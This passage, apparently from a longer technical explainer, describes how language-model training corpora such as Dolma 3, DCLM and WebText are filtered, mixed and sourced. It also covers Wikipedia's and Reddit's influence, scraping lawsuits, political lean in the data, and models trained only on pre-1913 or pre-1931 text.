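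The educational filter used for FineWeb-Edu also removed much of the informal writing, and models trained on what was left were worse at predicting ordinary speech. A developer who looked only at exam scores would not have noticed. The usual measure is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average penalty per token, so lower is better. On tweets in African American English, perplexity rose from 247 with FineWeb to 575 with FineWeb-Edu. On a matching set of tweets by white Americans, it rose proportionally less, from 99 to 192.

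### Choosing the proportions

A good recipe and a good physics lecture share little vocabulary, so ranking all pages on one scale would favour some subjects over others. The Allen Institute therefore first sorted the documents into 24 topics, from "Politics" to "Food and Dining", and then divided each topic into 20 equal tiers by quality score, making 480 groups. The topic sorting is approximate, since the classifier agreed with the reference labels on only 76% of 20,000 test pages.

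To decide how much of each topic to use, the researchers trained many tiny models, each with 30 million weights, on 3 billion tokens. Each model got a different random blend of topics. Their rule of thumb was five models per category, or about 120 models for 24 topics. They tested each model on questions with known answers and measured bits per byte, which is the model's penalty on the correct answer divided by the answer's length. For each task, they then fitted a formula that predicts this number from the blend, and searched for the blend with the best predicted average. They limited the search to blends that required no more than about four to seven passes through any category.

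The search gave science, mathematics and software development a far larger share of the blend than they have on the web. In a test on models with a billion weights, the new blend improved the average score across 54 tasks by 0.056 bits per byte. Scores worsened on 13 of the tasks, by at most 0.035.

These proportions are the best only for the tests that the researchers chose. When they repeated the search for mathematics alone, the resulting blend scored 0.586 on mathematics, against 0.617 for the general one (again, lower is better). Text about religion or fashion belongs in the blend only if it helps with the test questions, and many of those are about code while few are about fashion.

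The researchers' own web corpus wasn't ready, so they found the topic proportions using DCLM's and assumed the results would carry over. They took another shortcut by relying on models a thousand times smaller than the final one. DCLM offers decent evidence for doing that. Across ten ways of preparing the data, the scores of its models with 400 million weights correlated at 0.885 with those of its models with 7 billion. But that comparison covered whole corpora that differed a good deal, and fine adjustments between topics may not transfer as reliably.

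### Repeating the best pages

Within each topic, the institute discarded the worst 40% of the text and used the rest at a rate that rises with quality. If *x* is a page's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, then the number of times it appears is on average

f(*x*) = C(*x* − 0.4)^p · e^(λ(*x* − 0.4)) for *x* ≥ 0.4, and 0 below that.

Software looks for values of C, *p* and λ that make the area under the curve equal the tokens wanted from the topic divided by the tokens available, and that keep the top tier from appearing more than seven times on average.

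Suppose the plan calls for half of a topic's tokens, and the curve is a straight line, the simplest case (*p* = 1, λ = 0). The area under the line is 0.18 × C and must equal 0.5, so C is 2.78. The best 5% of the text then appears 1.6 times on average, and text just above the cut-off hardly appears at all. Topics given more weight in the plan need steeper curves, and their best pages appear close to seven times, the limit.

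The usual alternative is to keep everything above some threshold and treat it equally. Ettinger and colleagues compared this with the rising curve, using models with a billion weights. They kept the top 50%, 30%, 10% or 5%, and repeated each selection as often as a full-length run would need. Keeping the top 30% worked best of these, scoring 1.031 bits per byte on general questions and 0.880 on code (lower is better). The rising curve scored 1.000 and 0.719.

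### The finished mix

The institute added five other sources to the web pages, and arrived at 5.93 trillion tokens:

| Source | Tokens in the mix | Share | Average uses of each available token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Program code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
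| Scientific preprints in LaTeX | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The web portion contains 3.15 billion documents. That count apparently includes repeats, so at most about one in 80 of the documents the institute started with was used to train the model. Wikipedia's share is tiny, and the copy used dates from March 2023, well before the newest web pages.

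Common Crawl contains few PDFs, so the institute used its own crawler to collect 238 million of them, mainly from academic sites. Software converted them to text, and AI models checked the text for personal information. A research paper properly includes its authors' names and employers, so instead of deleting every name, the institute removed documents containing personal information only if they were of a type people don't normally publish, such as bank statements. This removed about 5% of the PDFs. Other filters removed more, leaving 108 million.

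After training on the mix, Olmo 3 goes through midtraining on another 100 billion tokens, of which more than half are synthetic, mostly mathematics, code and question-and-answer text. The phrase "offline copy of the web" describes most of the model's training text but leaves out the midtraining data.

### Whether filtering helps at all

Everything so far is based on the assumption that bad pages do harm. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) and found that it may be true only while computing is scarce.

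Researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM's unfiltered pool and made five filtered versions of it, the strictest using DCLM's full recipe. They then trained models of various sizes on each version, repeating the text as many times as gave the best result. They scored the models on how well they predicted the kind of text that filters are meant to keep, using three cleaned collections, one of them FineWeb-Edu. Among models with 15 million weights, those trained on the unfiltered sample never caught up with those trained on most of the filtered versions. With 330 million weights or more, models trained on the unfiltered sample did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions if training went on for long enough.

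The researchers then made the sample worse on purpose. Adding strings of random letters hurt small models, but larger ones nearly made up for the harm. They also added web pages with their words in random order, which still contain related words such as "France" and "Paris". These pages improved a model of 330 million weights in the end, even with twice as much scrambled text as real text.

They suggest that a large model can handle bad text in parts of itself that don't interfere with the rest, while a small one has no room. They prove a version of this for a much simpler system, a linear model with room for *r* patterns. If the data contains patterns of strength σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … , good and bad together, the lowest achievable error is

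Σ σ_j² over all *j* > *r*, plus unavoidable noise.

Once *r* covers all the patterns, the sum is zero and the bad ones do no harm. The proof assumes that inputs from different sources are perfectly separable, which real web pages are not.

The experiment's small scale limits what it shows about a corpus like Dolma 3. DCLM's recipe keeps 2.1% of the sample, or 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. A model trained repeatedly on so little text will eventually perform worse than one trained on fifty times as much, however messy the larger set is. On the full Common Crawl, the same recipe leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, which is enough that few developers run out.

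Raw text also needs more training to beat filtered text as the pool grows. A model with a billion weights trained on raw text needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to beat one trained on moderately filtered text, three passes for 2 billion tokens, and ten for 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extended the trend to all 240 trillion tokens and estimated that raw Common Crawl would beat the moderate filter at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the computation of the largest training run they cite, and roughly a million times what Olmo 3's larger model used. The estimate applies only to the moderate filter, which keeps 13% of the text, and assumes the trend holds over a 24,000-fold increase in pool size.

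The study did not try weighting or repeating the better pages, as Dolma 3 does, or look at later training stages. Its small sample contained few duplicates, and its pages from before 2023 contained little AI-written text, so the effects of both remain open. The study also deals mostly with text that is recognisably bad. The researchers expect a model to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads that claim often enough. In a brief check of Common Crawl pages on four exam subjects, they found at least ten times as many that supported the right answers as contradicted them.

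For now, a developer with an ordinary budget should filter its training text. For the largest companies, the more plausible lesson is to loosen their filters as their computing power grows, well before they have enough to do without them.

### Rules that throw out mathematics

A simpler reason to loosen some of the rules is that engineers tuned them on ordinary prose, so the rules often misclassify technical writing as junk. A page of formulas has few letters and many symbols, so it fails the same test as a page of garbled characters.

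*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, measured how much text the standard filtering rules throw away. The rules kept 32.6% of 39.1 billion English documents. When the team dropped five rules, relaxed three others, and exempted mathematics, science and code from all of them, 87.3% survived. A second filter, which judges the writing itself, then removed about a third of the surviving documents.

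The team also measured how evenly each corpus covers 26 broad themes. Raw Common Crawl is about as varied as a corpus divided equally among 22 themes, Dolma 3 as one divided among 17, and FineWeb-Edu as one divided among 13. In FineWeb-Edu, three themes make up nearly half of the documents.

When the team trained models of 3 billion weights on 200 billion tokens from each corpus, CuraWeb averaged 48.1% over ten tests, compared with 46.3% for DCLM's corpus, 45.3% for Dolma 3 and 44.3% for FineWeb-Edu. Meituan both built CuraWeb and chose the tests. The gaps are modest except on MMLU, where CuraWeb led Dolma 3 by 6.6 points. The comparison also probably leaves out part of Dolma 3's strength, because the models seem to have been trained only on its web pages and not on the institute's separate collections of mathematical pages and academic PDFs, which restore some of what its rules remove.

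The American company Reflection AI reached a similar conclusion with a much larger corpus. It found that the standard rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of the text in the technical web pages it had selected for its model Beam. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the distinct text in the corpus, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### What companies do not publish

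Beam also shows how much a relatively open company discloses. Reflection AI lets anyone download the weights, and reports that the model's 23.8 trillion training tokens were 35% code, 35% English web pages, 24% science and mathematics, and 5% web pages in other languages. But the 245 billion raw pages came from Common Crawl and unnamed "third-party providers", the software that extracted their text is proprietary, and the company doesn't identify the AI models that judged quality. Outsiders can't find out whether a particular page was in the corpus.

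Most companies say less about how they select training text. Penedo and colleagues call selection methods "closely guarded trade secrets", and note that Meta and Mistral released the weights of leading models while saying very little about the training text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't even release the weights of their main models. Companies that disclose less probably follow basic steps similar to the published ones, since they all face the same spam and duplicates. But their proportions of each type of text could be very different, just as the share of code in Beam's training text is five times that in Olmo 3's.

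Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that even with the training text fully published, nobody can confirm that Olmo's weights came from that text alone. Computers round after every addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added, and different processors add in different orders. Someone who repeated the training exactly would therefore get slightly different weights, and could not tell whether the difference came from rounding or from a few undisclosed documents. The released mix is also a reconstruction of the text Olmo was trained on.

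The company Gensyn trained a model using a fixed order for every addition, which slowed training somewhat. Anyone can now rerun a single training step on a home computer and check that the result matches to the last digit, and enough volunteers could together check the whole run. The model has 1.6 billion weights, a twentieth as many as the larger Olmo 3 model.

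## What Wikipedia and social media contribute

Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the tokens in Dolma 3, and Reddit isn't on the list of sources. Wikipedia and Reddit still affected what Olmo 3 learned. Developers train on the text of such sites and also use them to help decide which other pages to keep, because a vote on Reddit or a footnote in Wikipedia suggests that somebody found a page useful.

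### Pages that Reddit users liked

OpenAI built a corpus called WebText for its 2019 model GPT-2. Paying people to sort a full web crawl would have cost too much, so Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, relied on Reddit users' votes. They collected the outside pages that people had linked to on Reddit by December 2017, and kept those whose post had at least three "karma" (upvotes minus downvotes). A new post starts at one, so two upvotes from readers were enough.

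The 45 million links yielded about 40 gigabytes of text after cleaning. WebText contains the pages that Reddit users recommended, but not the users' own discussions. OpenAI also left out Wikipedia because many of the tests it planned to run were based on Wikipedia articles. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes a later version that added links from January to October 2018, selected by the same rule.

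OpenAI never released WebText, but volunteers rebuilt it as OpenWebText. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 1% of OpenWebText's 311,000 domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* were the two largest sources, and nine of the top ten were British, American or Canadian news organisations. Reddit's users, who in effect selected the pages, were an unusual group. In 2016, 71% were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, against 19% conservative.

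### What GPT-3 read more than once

For GPT-3, OpenAI combined the enlarged WebText with Common Crawl, Wikipedia and two collections of books. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, published the proportions for a training run of 300 billion tokens:

| Source | Tokens available | Share of training | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
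| WebText2 | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

People often credit Common Crawl with more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens. That was its share of the text OpenAI had collected, but only 60% of what the model read. A sentence from Wikipedia came up nearly eight times as often as a sentence from Common Crawl. (The columns don't quite agree. 22% of 300 billion tokens would be 3.5 passes through WebText2, not 2.9.)

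Wikipedia and Reddit also influenced which Common Crawl pages GPT-3 saw. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books from ordinary crawled pages. The classifier gave every page a score *s* from 0 to 1, and OpenAI kept the page with probability

(2 − *s*)^−9.

OpenAI always kept a page that looked exactly like the good examples. The chance of keeping a page was 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and about 0.2% at 0. OpenAI kept a few low-scoring pages so that the corpus would include some text unlike the examples.

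Other developers soon varied the method. The Pile, an open corpus, used pages linked from Reddit as good examples, while Meta used pages cited as references in Wikipedia articles for its first Llama model. Wikipedia made up 2% of the training text for DeepMind's Gopher model, enough to cover it once in full, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021).

Open corpora of the last few years have mostly stopped using Wikipedia as a guide to good text, but they still use Reddit. The DCLM and Dolma 3 classifiers used text from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum as good examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that DCLM's good examples included neither Wikipedia nor books.

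The change affects what models are good at. For *SmolLM2* (2025), researchers trained one test model on 350 billion tokens of DCLM and another on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu, which favours teaching material. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on school and university exam questions, while the DCLM model did better on two tests of everyday common sense, which fits its more conversational text. A blend of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched the better model on most of the tests.

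It's less clear what the Reddit-trained classifier is responding to. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined the pages it ranked highest and lowest and found unexpected patterns. The paper suggests that the classifier may have partly learned surface features, such as symbols that are common in the good examples and rare on the web.

### From articles to exam questions

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 10 billion tokens of Wikipedia, counting repeats. The Allen Institute used 2.5 billion in pretraining Olmo 3, although the whole pretraining run was about twenty times as long as GPT-3's. It makes up part of the difference in midtraining, where it uses Wikipedia, along with Reddit, as source material for questions.

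To build the Reddit-to-Flashcards dataset, the institute picked forums on academic subjects and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn posts and their replies into multiple-choice questions in seven formats. The midtraining mix contains 101 million of the resulting documents, which average only 58 tokens each but make up 5.9% of the mix. For Wiki-to-RCQA, another AI model wrote reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. These make up another 3% of the mix, or 3 billion tokens, which is more than Wikipedia itself contributes to pretraining.

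Ettinger and colleagues tested each set by training a partly trained model on another 10 billion tokens. In the Reddit test, half of those tokens were flashcards and half were web pages. The resulting model scored 3 points higher on MMLU than a model that got only web pages, and just over 2 points higher on a group of multiple-choice tests outside science. In a similar test, the Wikipedia questions raised scores by nearly 2 points on a group of question-answering tests.

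Some of these gains probably come from practice with the type of test. MMLU and the flashcards both use multiple-choice questions. Two of the reading tests that improved, SQuAD and DROP, are built from Wikipedia passages, though the institute searched its midtraining text for copies of test questions and removed them. The results show that rewritten text helps on these tests, but not how much of the improvement comes from learning about the world and how much from learning how to answer the questions.

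Together the two sets make up only about 0.15% of the model's pretraining and midtraining data. But they come late in training, and Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that models memorise data from near the end most strongly.

Wikipedia's text also reaches a model through other websites. Bloggers quote it, teachers base worksheets on it, and travel sites paste in its descriptions of towns. Duplicate removal misses most of this. Suppose a blog post has 1,000 distinct five-word runs and shares 300 of them with a Wikipedia article that has 3,000. The Jaccard similarity is 300/3,700, or 0.08, and Dolma 3's settings rarely catch anything below 0.5. Wikipedia's real share of the training text is therefore above 0.04%, but it is hard to measure how far above.

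### Who may copy what in 2026

Until 2023, anyone could download most of Reddit's history from a public archive called Pushshift. Reddit then cut off the archive's access and began charging for bulk use. In 2024 it licensed its posts to Google, for a reported $60 million a year, and to OpenAI, and it changed its robots.txt file to disallow crawlers without an agreement. Common Crawl's newer snapshots should therefore contain almost no Reddit pages, though the older ones still have them. A company with a licence can save current posts to disk and carry them to an offline cluster, while other companies have only older copies that end a few years ago.

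Reddit also sued Anthropic in California in 2025, alleging that the company's bots copied posts to train Claude. Anthropic had the case moved to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. In March 2026 a federal judge disagreed and sent all five claims, including breach of contract and trespass, back to state court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). The ruling decides only which court will hear the case, but it matters for training. AI companies have defended themselves in cases about books by arguing "fair use", an exception in American copyright law that is no defence to breach of contract.

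Reddit also accuses Anthropic of ignoring users' privacy choices. Any stored copy makes those choices hard to respect, because a deleted post stays in every snapshot that already contains it, and a model trained on the post can't easily unlearn it.

In a separate suit, Reddit alleges that SerpApi took its posts for Perplexity, an AI search company, from Google's search results. By early August 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan had largely refused to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Mike Masnick had argued against the suit in Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025). If Reddit's account is right, blocking crawlers doesn't keep a site's text out of a corpus while a search engine still displays that text publicly.

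AI developers that own social networks train on their users' posts and restrict competitors from doing the same. Facebook has long blocked Common Crawl, but Meta trains its own models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 its privacy director confirmed to an Australian Senate inquiry that this covered adults' public posts back to 2007. Meta started using Europeans' posts only in May 2025, after regulators had asked it to delay, and it lets users there object. X uses public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and since 2025 its terms have forbidden developers who get posts through its data service from training large models on them. Tegmark's Omegas had Twitter and much of Facebook on the same disks, but a real company would now struggle to get permission for both.

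News sites are also closing to AI crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative studied C4, an older corpus made from Common Crawl. Within about a year, new robots.txt rules had closed roughly 5% of C4's text to AI crawlers, but more than 28% of its most important and best-maintained sources. *The New York Times*, which now blocks Common Crawl, was the fourth-largest source in OpenWebText. A developer who rebuilt WebText today from the same kind of links would find many of the most popular pages missing.

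Anyone can still download all of Wikipedia, and the text that Dolma 3 drew on comes to perhaps 15 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, also sells a faster service. Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity among its partners, and offers a complete file for each language, updated hourly. An offline cluster could therefore hold a nearly current copy, so Dolma 3's builders used the March 2023 edition by choice, not because access was limited. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports, though, that the foundation slows down some scrapers.

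The foundation worries more about chatbots that answer from Wikipedia than about training. Volunteers write the articles, search engines send readers, and a few readers become editors or donors. In a study, the think tank Open Future and Wikimedia's Swiss chapter argue that this cycle is breaking, according to ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's Greek summary, *Τα «σκοτεινά κοινά»* (2026). If it breaks, later snapshots will contain Wikipedia articles that fewer people have corrected.

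In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation asked to file a brief in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI. The foundation argues that training on copied pages is probably fair use, but that fetching pages live and reproducing them in an answer probably isn't (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*). It wants chatbots that copy from Wikipedia live to give credit and follow the site's licence. By early November, the judge had not decided whether to accept the brief. Such a ruling would make training on a stored copy legally safer than fetching pages live.

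### Whose writing passes the filter

Gururangan and colleagues studied whose writing a filter like GPT-3's scores highest. They rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description, using Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books as the good examples, and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School papers suit this test because they cover similar subjects everywhere, and census data are available for the area around each school.

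Papers from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. A regression on 968 schools estimated that, with the other factors held fixed, a paper from a wholly urban county would score 6.9 points out of 100 higher than one from a wholly rural county. Scores rose by 1 point with each doubling of local home values, and by 1 point with each 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with degrees.

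These effects look small but add up. The regression predicts a score about 0.13 higher for a paper in a wholly urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 than for one in a wholly rural county where the figures are 15% and $100,000. Under OpenAI's sampling rule, raising a page's score from 0.20 to 0.33 increases its chance of being kept from 0.5% to 1%. That calculation assumes the rebuilt classifier scores pages much as OpenAI's did, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. The regression also explains only 14% of the variation between schools, so most of the variation has other causes.

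An article's subject affects its score more than place does. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The classifier seems to have learned the topics and style of newspapers.

Its scores did not reflect accuracy. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same. Pulitzer Prize-winning nonfiction and novels scored higher than prize-winning poetry and plays, and so did fan fiction. This is a serious weakness if a developer hopes to use resemblance to Wikipedia as a proxy for accuracy.

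The school papers are a narrow sample, but a much broader study also found that such filters select by subject. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites with a page where the owners describe themselves. Four of the filters were classifiers that differed only in their examples of good text, such as Wikipedia articles or pages linked from Reddit, and some of these four behaved like filters for particular topics.

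Another filter scores pages by how well a small model trained on Wikipedia predicts them. Its ranking of 50 topics had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from a program that only detects whether a page is in English. Both gave low scores to topics such as fashion and online shopping, where many pages consist of product names and were probably built around pictures.

*Data Caricatures* (2025) examined 16 filters, including the one trained on "Explain Like I'm Five", and found that most were more likely to keep text in mainstream white American English than text in African American English.

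Wikipedia's coverage is uneven even before any filtering. Most of its editors are men, and few live in rural areas. Gururangan and colleagues note that of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most, seven are American presidents, two are major figures in Christianity, and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

### Political views

Reddit's users lean liberal, so a corpus that depends on their votes might lean the same way. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) had AI models label 473,837 documents from Dolma 3, leaving out code and mathematics. The models classed 3.84% as left-leaning, 2.17% as right-leaning and the rest as neutral, a left-to-right ratio of 1.77 to 1. The true ratio may be higher, because in a test on news articles the models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

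The study doesn't break these figures down by source, but it also covers RefinedWeb, another Common Crawl corpus, which was cleaned with rules and without a classifier trained on Reddit or Wikipedia. RefinedWeb's ratio is 2.27 to 1, so it leans further left than Dolma 3. The two corpora differ in other ways too, but Reddit's influence on the filter is probably not the main reason Dolma 3 leans left. The crawled web seems to lean left already.

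Ceron and colleagues tested whether models share the political positions in their training text. They asked models to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and compared the answers with the text's positions on eight policy issues. After pretraining, Olmo 3's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with the positions in its training text, Dolma 3, though with only eight issues the plausible range is 0.62 to 0.99.

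The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show the text caused the views. The positions expressed in the study's pretraining corpora are so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that Olmo 3's views would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on about as well as its own. The most lopsided collection was the set of examples that teach Olmo 3 to follow instructions, which is much smaller than any of these corpora. In it, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by more than six to one.

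## Models trained on text from before a fixed date

A model can't learn from text written after its training data was saved, so it has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which it has learned little or nothing about the world. The effect is hard to study in a modern model because only a year or two of events have happened since the cutoff. Several groups have therefore trained models only on text from before 1913 or 1931, which leaves about a century of known events to test them with.

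Historians want such models because a modern model playing, say, a diplomat in 1913 has been trained on accounts of the war that began the next year. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. Modern style is also hard to remove. When Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave a current model examples of period prose and asked for more, the results didn't match the period's style. Further training on old text produced imitations that fooled an automated judge but not human readers.

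### Corpora that stop in 1913 and 1930

Göttlich and his colleagues at the University of Zurich built a family of models called Ranke-4B, named after the nineteenth-century historian Leopold von Ranke. Each model has 4 billion weights and was trained on 80 billion tokens. The cutoff years for the training text are 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946.

Larger models followed in 2026. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They chose that date because American copyright on works up to 1930 has expired. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and a corpus of 54 billion tokens. Nearly 98% of that corpus comes from books in Harvard's library. The corpus is less than a hundredth the size of Dolma 3, and no new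 text from the period can be written to enlarge it.

Date-limited models also exist in other languages, such as *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which was trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Some English series have a new cutoff every year and are intended for finance and forecasting. Testing whether a model could have predicted the markets in 2015 requires one that wasn't trained on text about 2016.

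### Keeping later text out

Sorting text by publication date is unreliable because library records are often wrong. In a Hacker News discussion, *History LLMs* (iamwil, 2025), Göttlich explained that the Zurich team drops documents with a doubtful date and uses the latest date if a document has several possible ones. During training, the team also checks that the model is learning facts from before the cutoff and not from after it.

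Even a correctly dated book can contain later text, because a modern edition may have a new introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to spot documents containing phrases that don't belong in text from before 1931. Luo and colleagues deleted library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. An earlier model by Grigorian and Yaghoobian, trained on Victorian London text, sometimes produced the words "Digitized by Google".

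All this text was on paper and had to be scanned, and conventional transcription software misreads much of it. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, training on the software's transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on transcriptions made by people, and simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%. Newer AI transcribers make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

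Teaching the model to answer questions can also introduce modern influences, since the usual examples come from modern people or modern AI. Levine and colleagues made their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Anthropic's Claude to judge the answers, and an early version of talkie wrote in listicles after this stage. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, in which an example answer may contain only words from a given pre-1913 passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "thou".

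### What leaked

The filters still missed some later text. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, a version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt, who first won the office in 1932, and listed three of his laws. It dated two of them to 1935, though Congress passed both in 1933. The 13-billion-weight version also has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

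Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their likely sources. The model correctly said that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The first fact appears in a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, and the second in a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The catalogue may date a series by its first year, which was 1882 for *Mineral Resources* and 1789 for the *Journal*, so volumes from long after the cutoff were mistaken for old books.

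To count leaks, the researchers took 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the last four centuries. They gave each model a description of an event and asked what it was and when it happened. The strict score required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the description. The relaxed score didn't require the year. An AI model judged the answers.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict / relaxed) | Later events recalled (strict / relaxed) |
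|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The right-hand column is reassuring only to the extent that the models do well in the column before it. TypewriterLM fails the strict test on 94% of the events it was supposed to learn about, so it would probably also fail on most events that had leaked. TimeCapsule's perfect record is almost no evidence against leakage. Luo and colleagues didn't test Ranke-4B, so its filter is hard to compare with the others.

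These teams tried to remove every document written after the cutoff date and knew roughly what to look for, but they still missed some. A developer who wants to remove a subject rather than a time period has much the same problem.

### What the models could work out

The *On what data is it trained?* thread on Hacker News quotes the Zurich project's example of what a cutoff does. When the question is about the gravest dangers to peace, the 1913 model's answer is tensions in the Balkans or Austro-German ambitions. The answer is sensible, but it shows little about foresight because both topics were in the newspapers of the time and in the training corpus.

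Researchers also use a more systematic measure called surprise, in bits per byte, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to a short description of an event. In Luo and colleagues' test, talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.61 on later ones. For a 50-character description, that is 57 bits against 80, which means the model gives the later description about a ten-millionth of the probability it gives the earlier one. Levine and colleagues tested talkie on nearly 5,000 events from *The New York Times* and found that its surprise rose after 1930, climbed most for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

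A rise in a model's surprise at events after its cutoff may have causes other than the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff on a dynastic history covering 1645 to 1911. Surprise rose for events after 1840, as expected, but it also rose by a factor of 1.09 in a model whose training text included that history. Later events may be harder to predict for a model trained on older prose, whether or not its training text describes them.

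The curves can also fail to show that a model was trained on text from after its cutoff date. GPT-1900's surprise is 40% higher for events after 1900 than for earlier ones, one of the sharpest rises in Luo and colleagues' comparison. But the base version they measured was trained on some text from after 1900, according to the model card of a cleaner version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

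Programming is a better test of reasoning, since nobody in 1930 had seen a programming language. Levine and colleagues showed their models a few working Python programs and gave each model 100 attempts at every new problem, of which the models solved a few. In the best example, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the function that decodes it by changing one character, a plus sign to a minus. All the other successes were one-line programs or small changes to an example. Models of the same design trained on the web did far better, although the older-text models improved slowly as they got larger.

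Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has suggested the much harder test of whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Models that recall a third or less of the events in their training text do not yet provide a fair trial of this idea.

When asked about something absent from their training text, these models usually explain it using concepts from that text. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) reports that its Victorian model explained a computer as a "hypertrophied lung".

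Training a model only on old text doesn't make it a reliable source on that period. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests about the past, talkie's chat version scored 23 out of 100, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. Gemini was trained on a century of later writing about the same events, and is a far more capable model in general. When people rated how authentic the writing was, talkie scored higher than Gemini, 32 to 27. A modern model is therefore the better source for facts about 1913, and an old one is useful only for seeing what people of the time took for granted.

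### Why an ordinary model has no single cutoff

Companies usually publish one cutoff date for a model. Olmo 3's training text has at least four:

| Source | Newest text |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | December 2024 |
| Mathematical web pages | September 2024 |
| Scientific preprints | April 2023 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | March 2023 |

Olmo 3 could therefore have read news reports of an election in November 2024, while its encyclopedia still described the previous government.

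The December 2024 crawl records what was online that month, but most of those pages were older. People also go on writing about an event for years, so the last few months before a cutoff are always thinly covered. The historical models' training text is also spread unevenly over time. TypewriterLM's cutoff is 1913, but most of its text is from the nineteenth century, and when asked what a coach is, it describes a vehicle drawn by two horses.

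Thin coverage matters because of how the model learns. Suppose that a town elected a new mayor in mid-2024, and that 95 pages in the corpus name the old mayor and 5 the new one. If the model gives the old name probability *p* and the new name 1 − *p*, its average penalty is

−0.95 ln *p* − 0.05 ln(1 − *p*),

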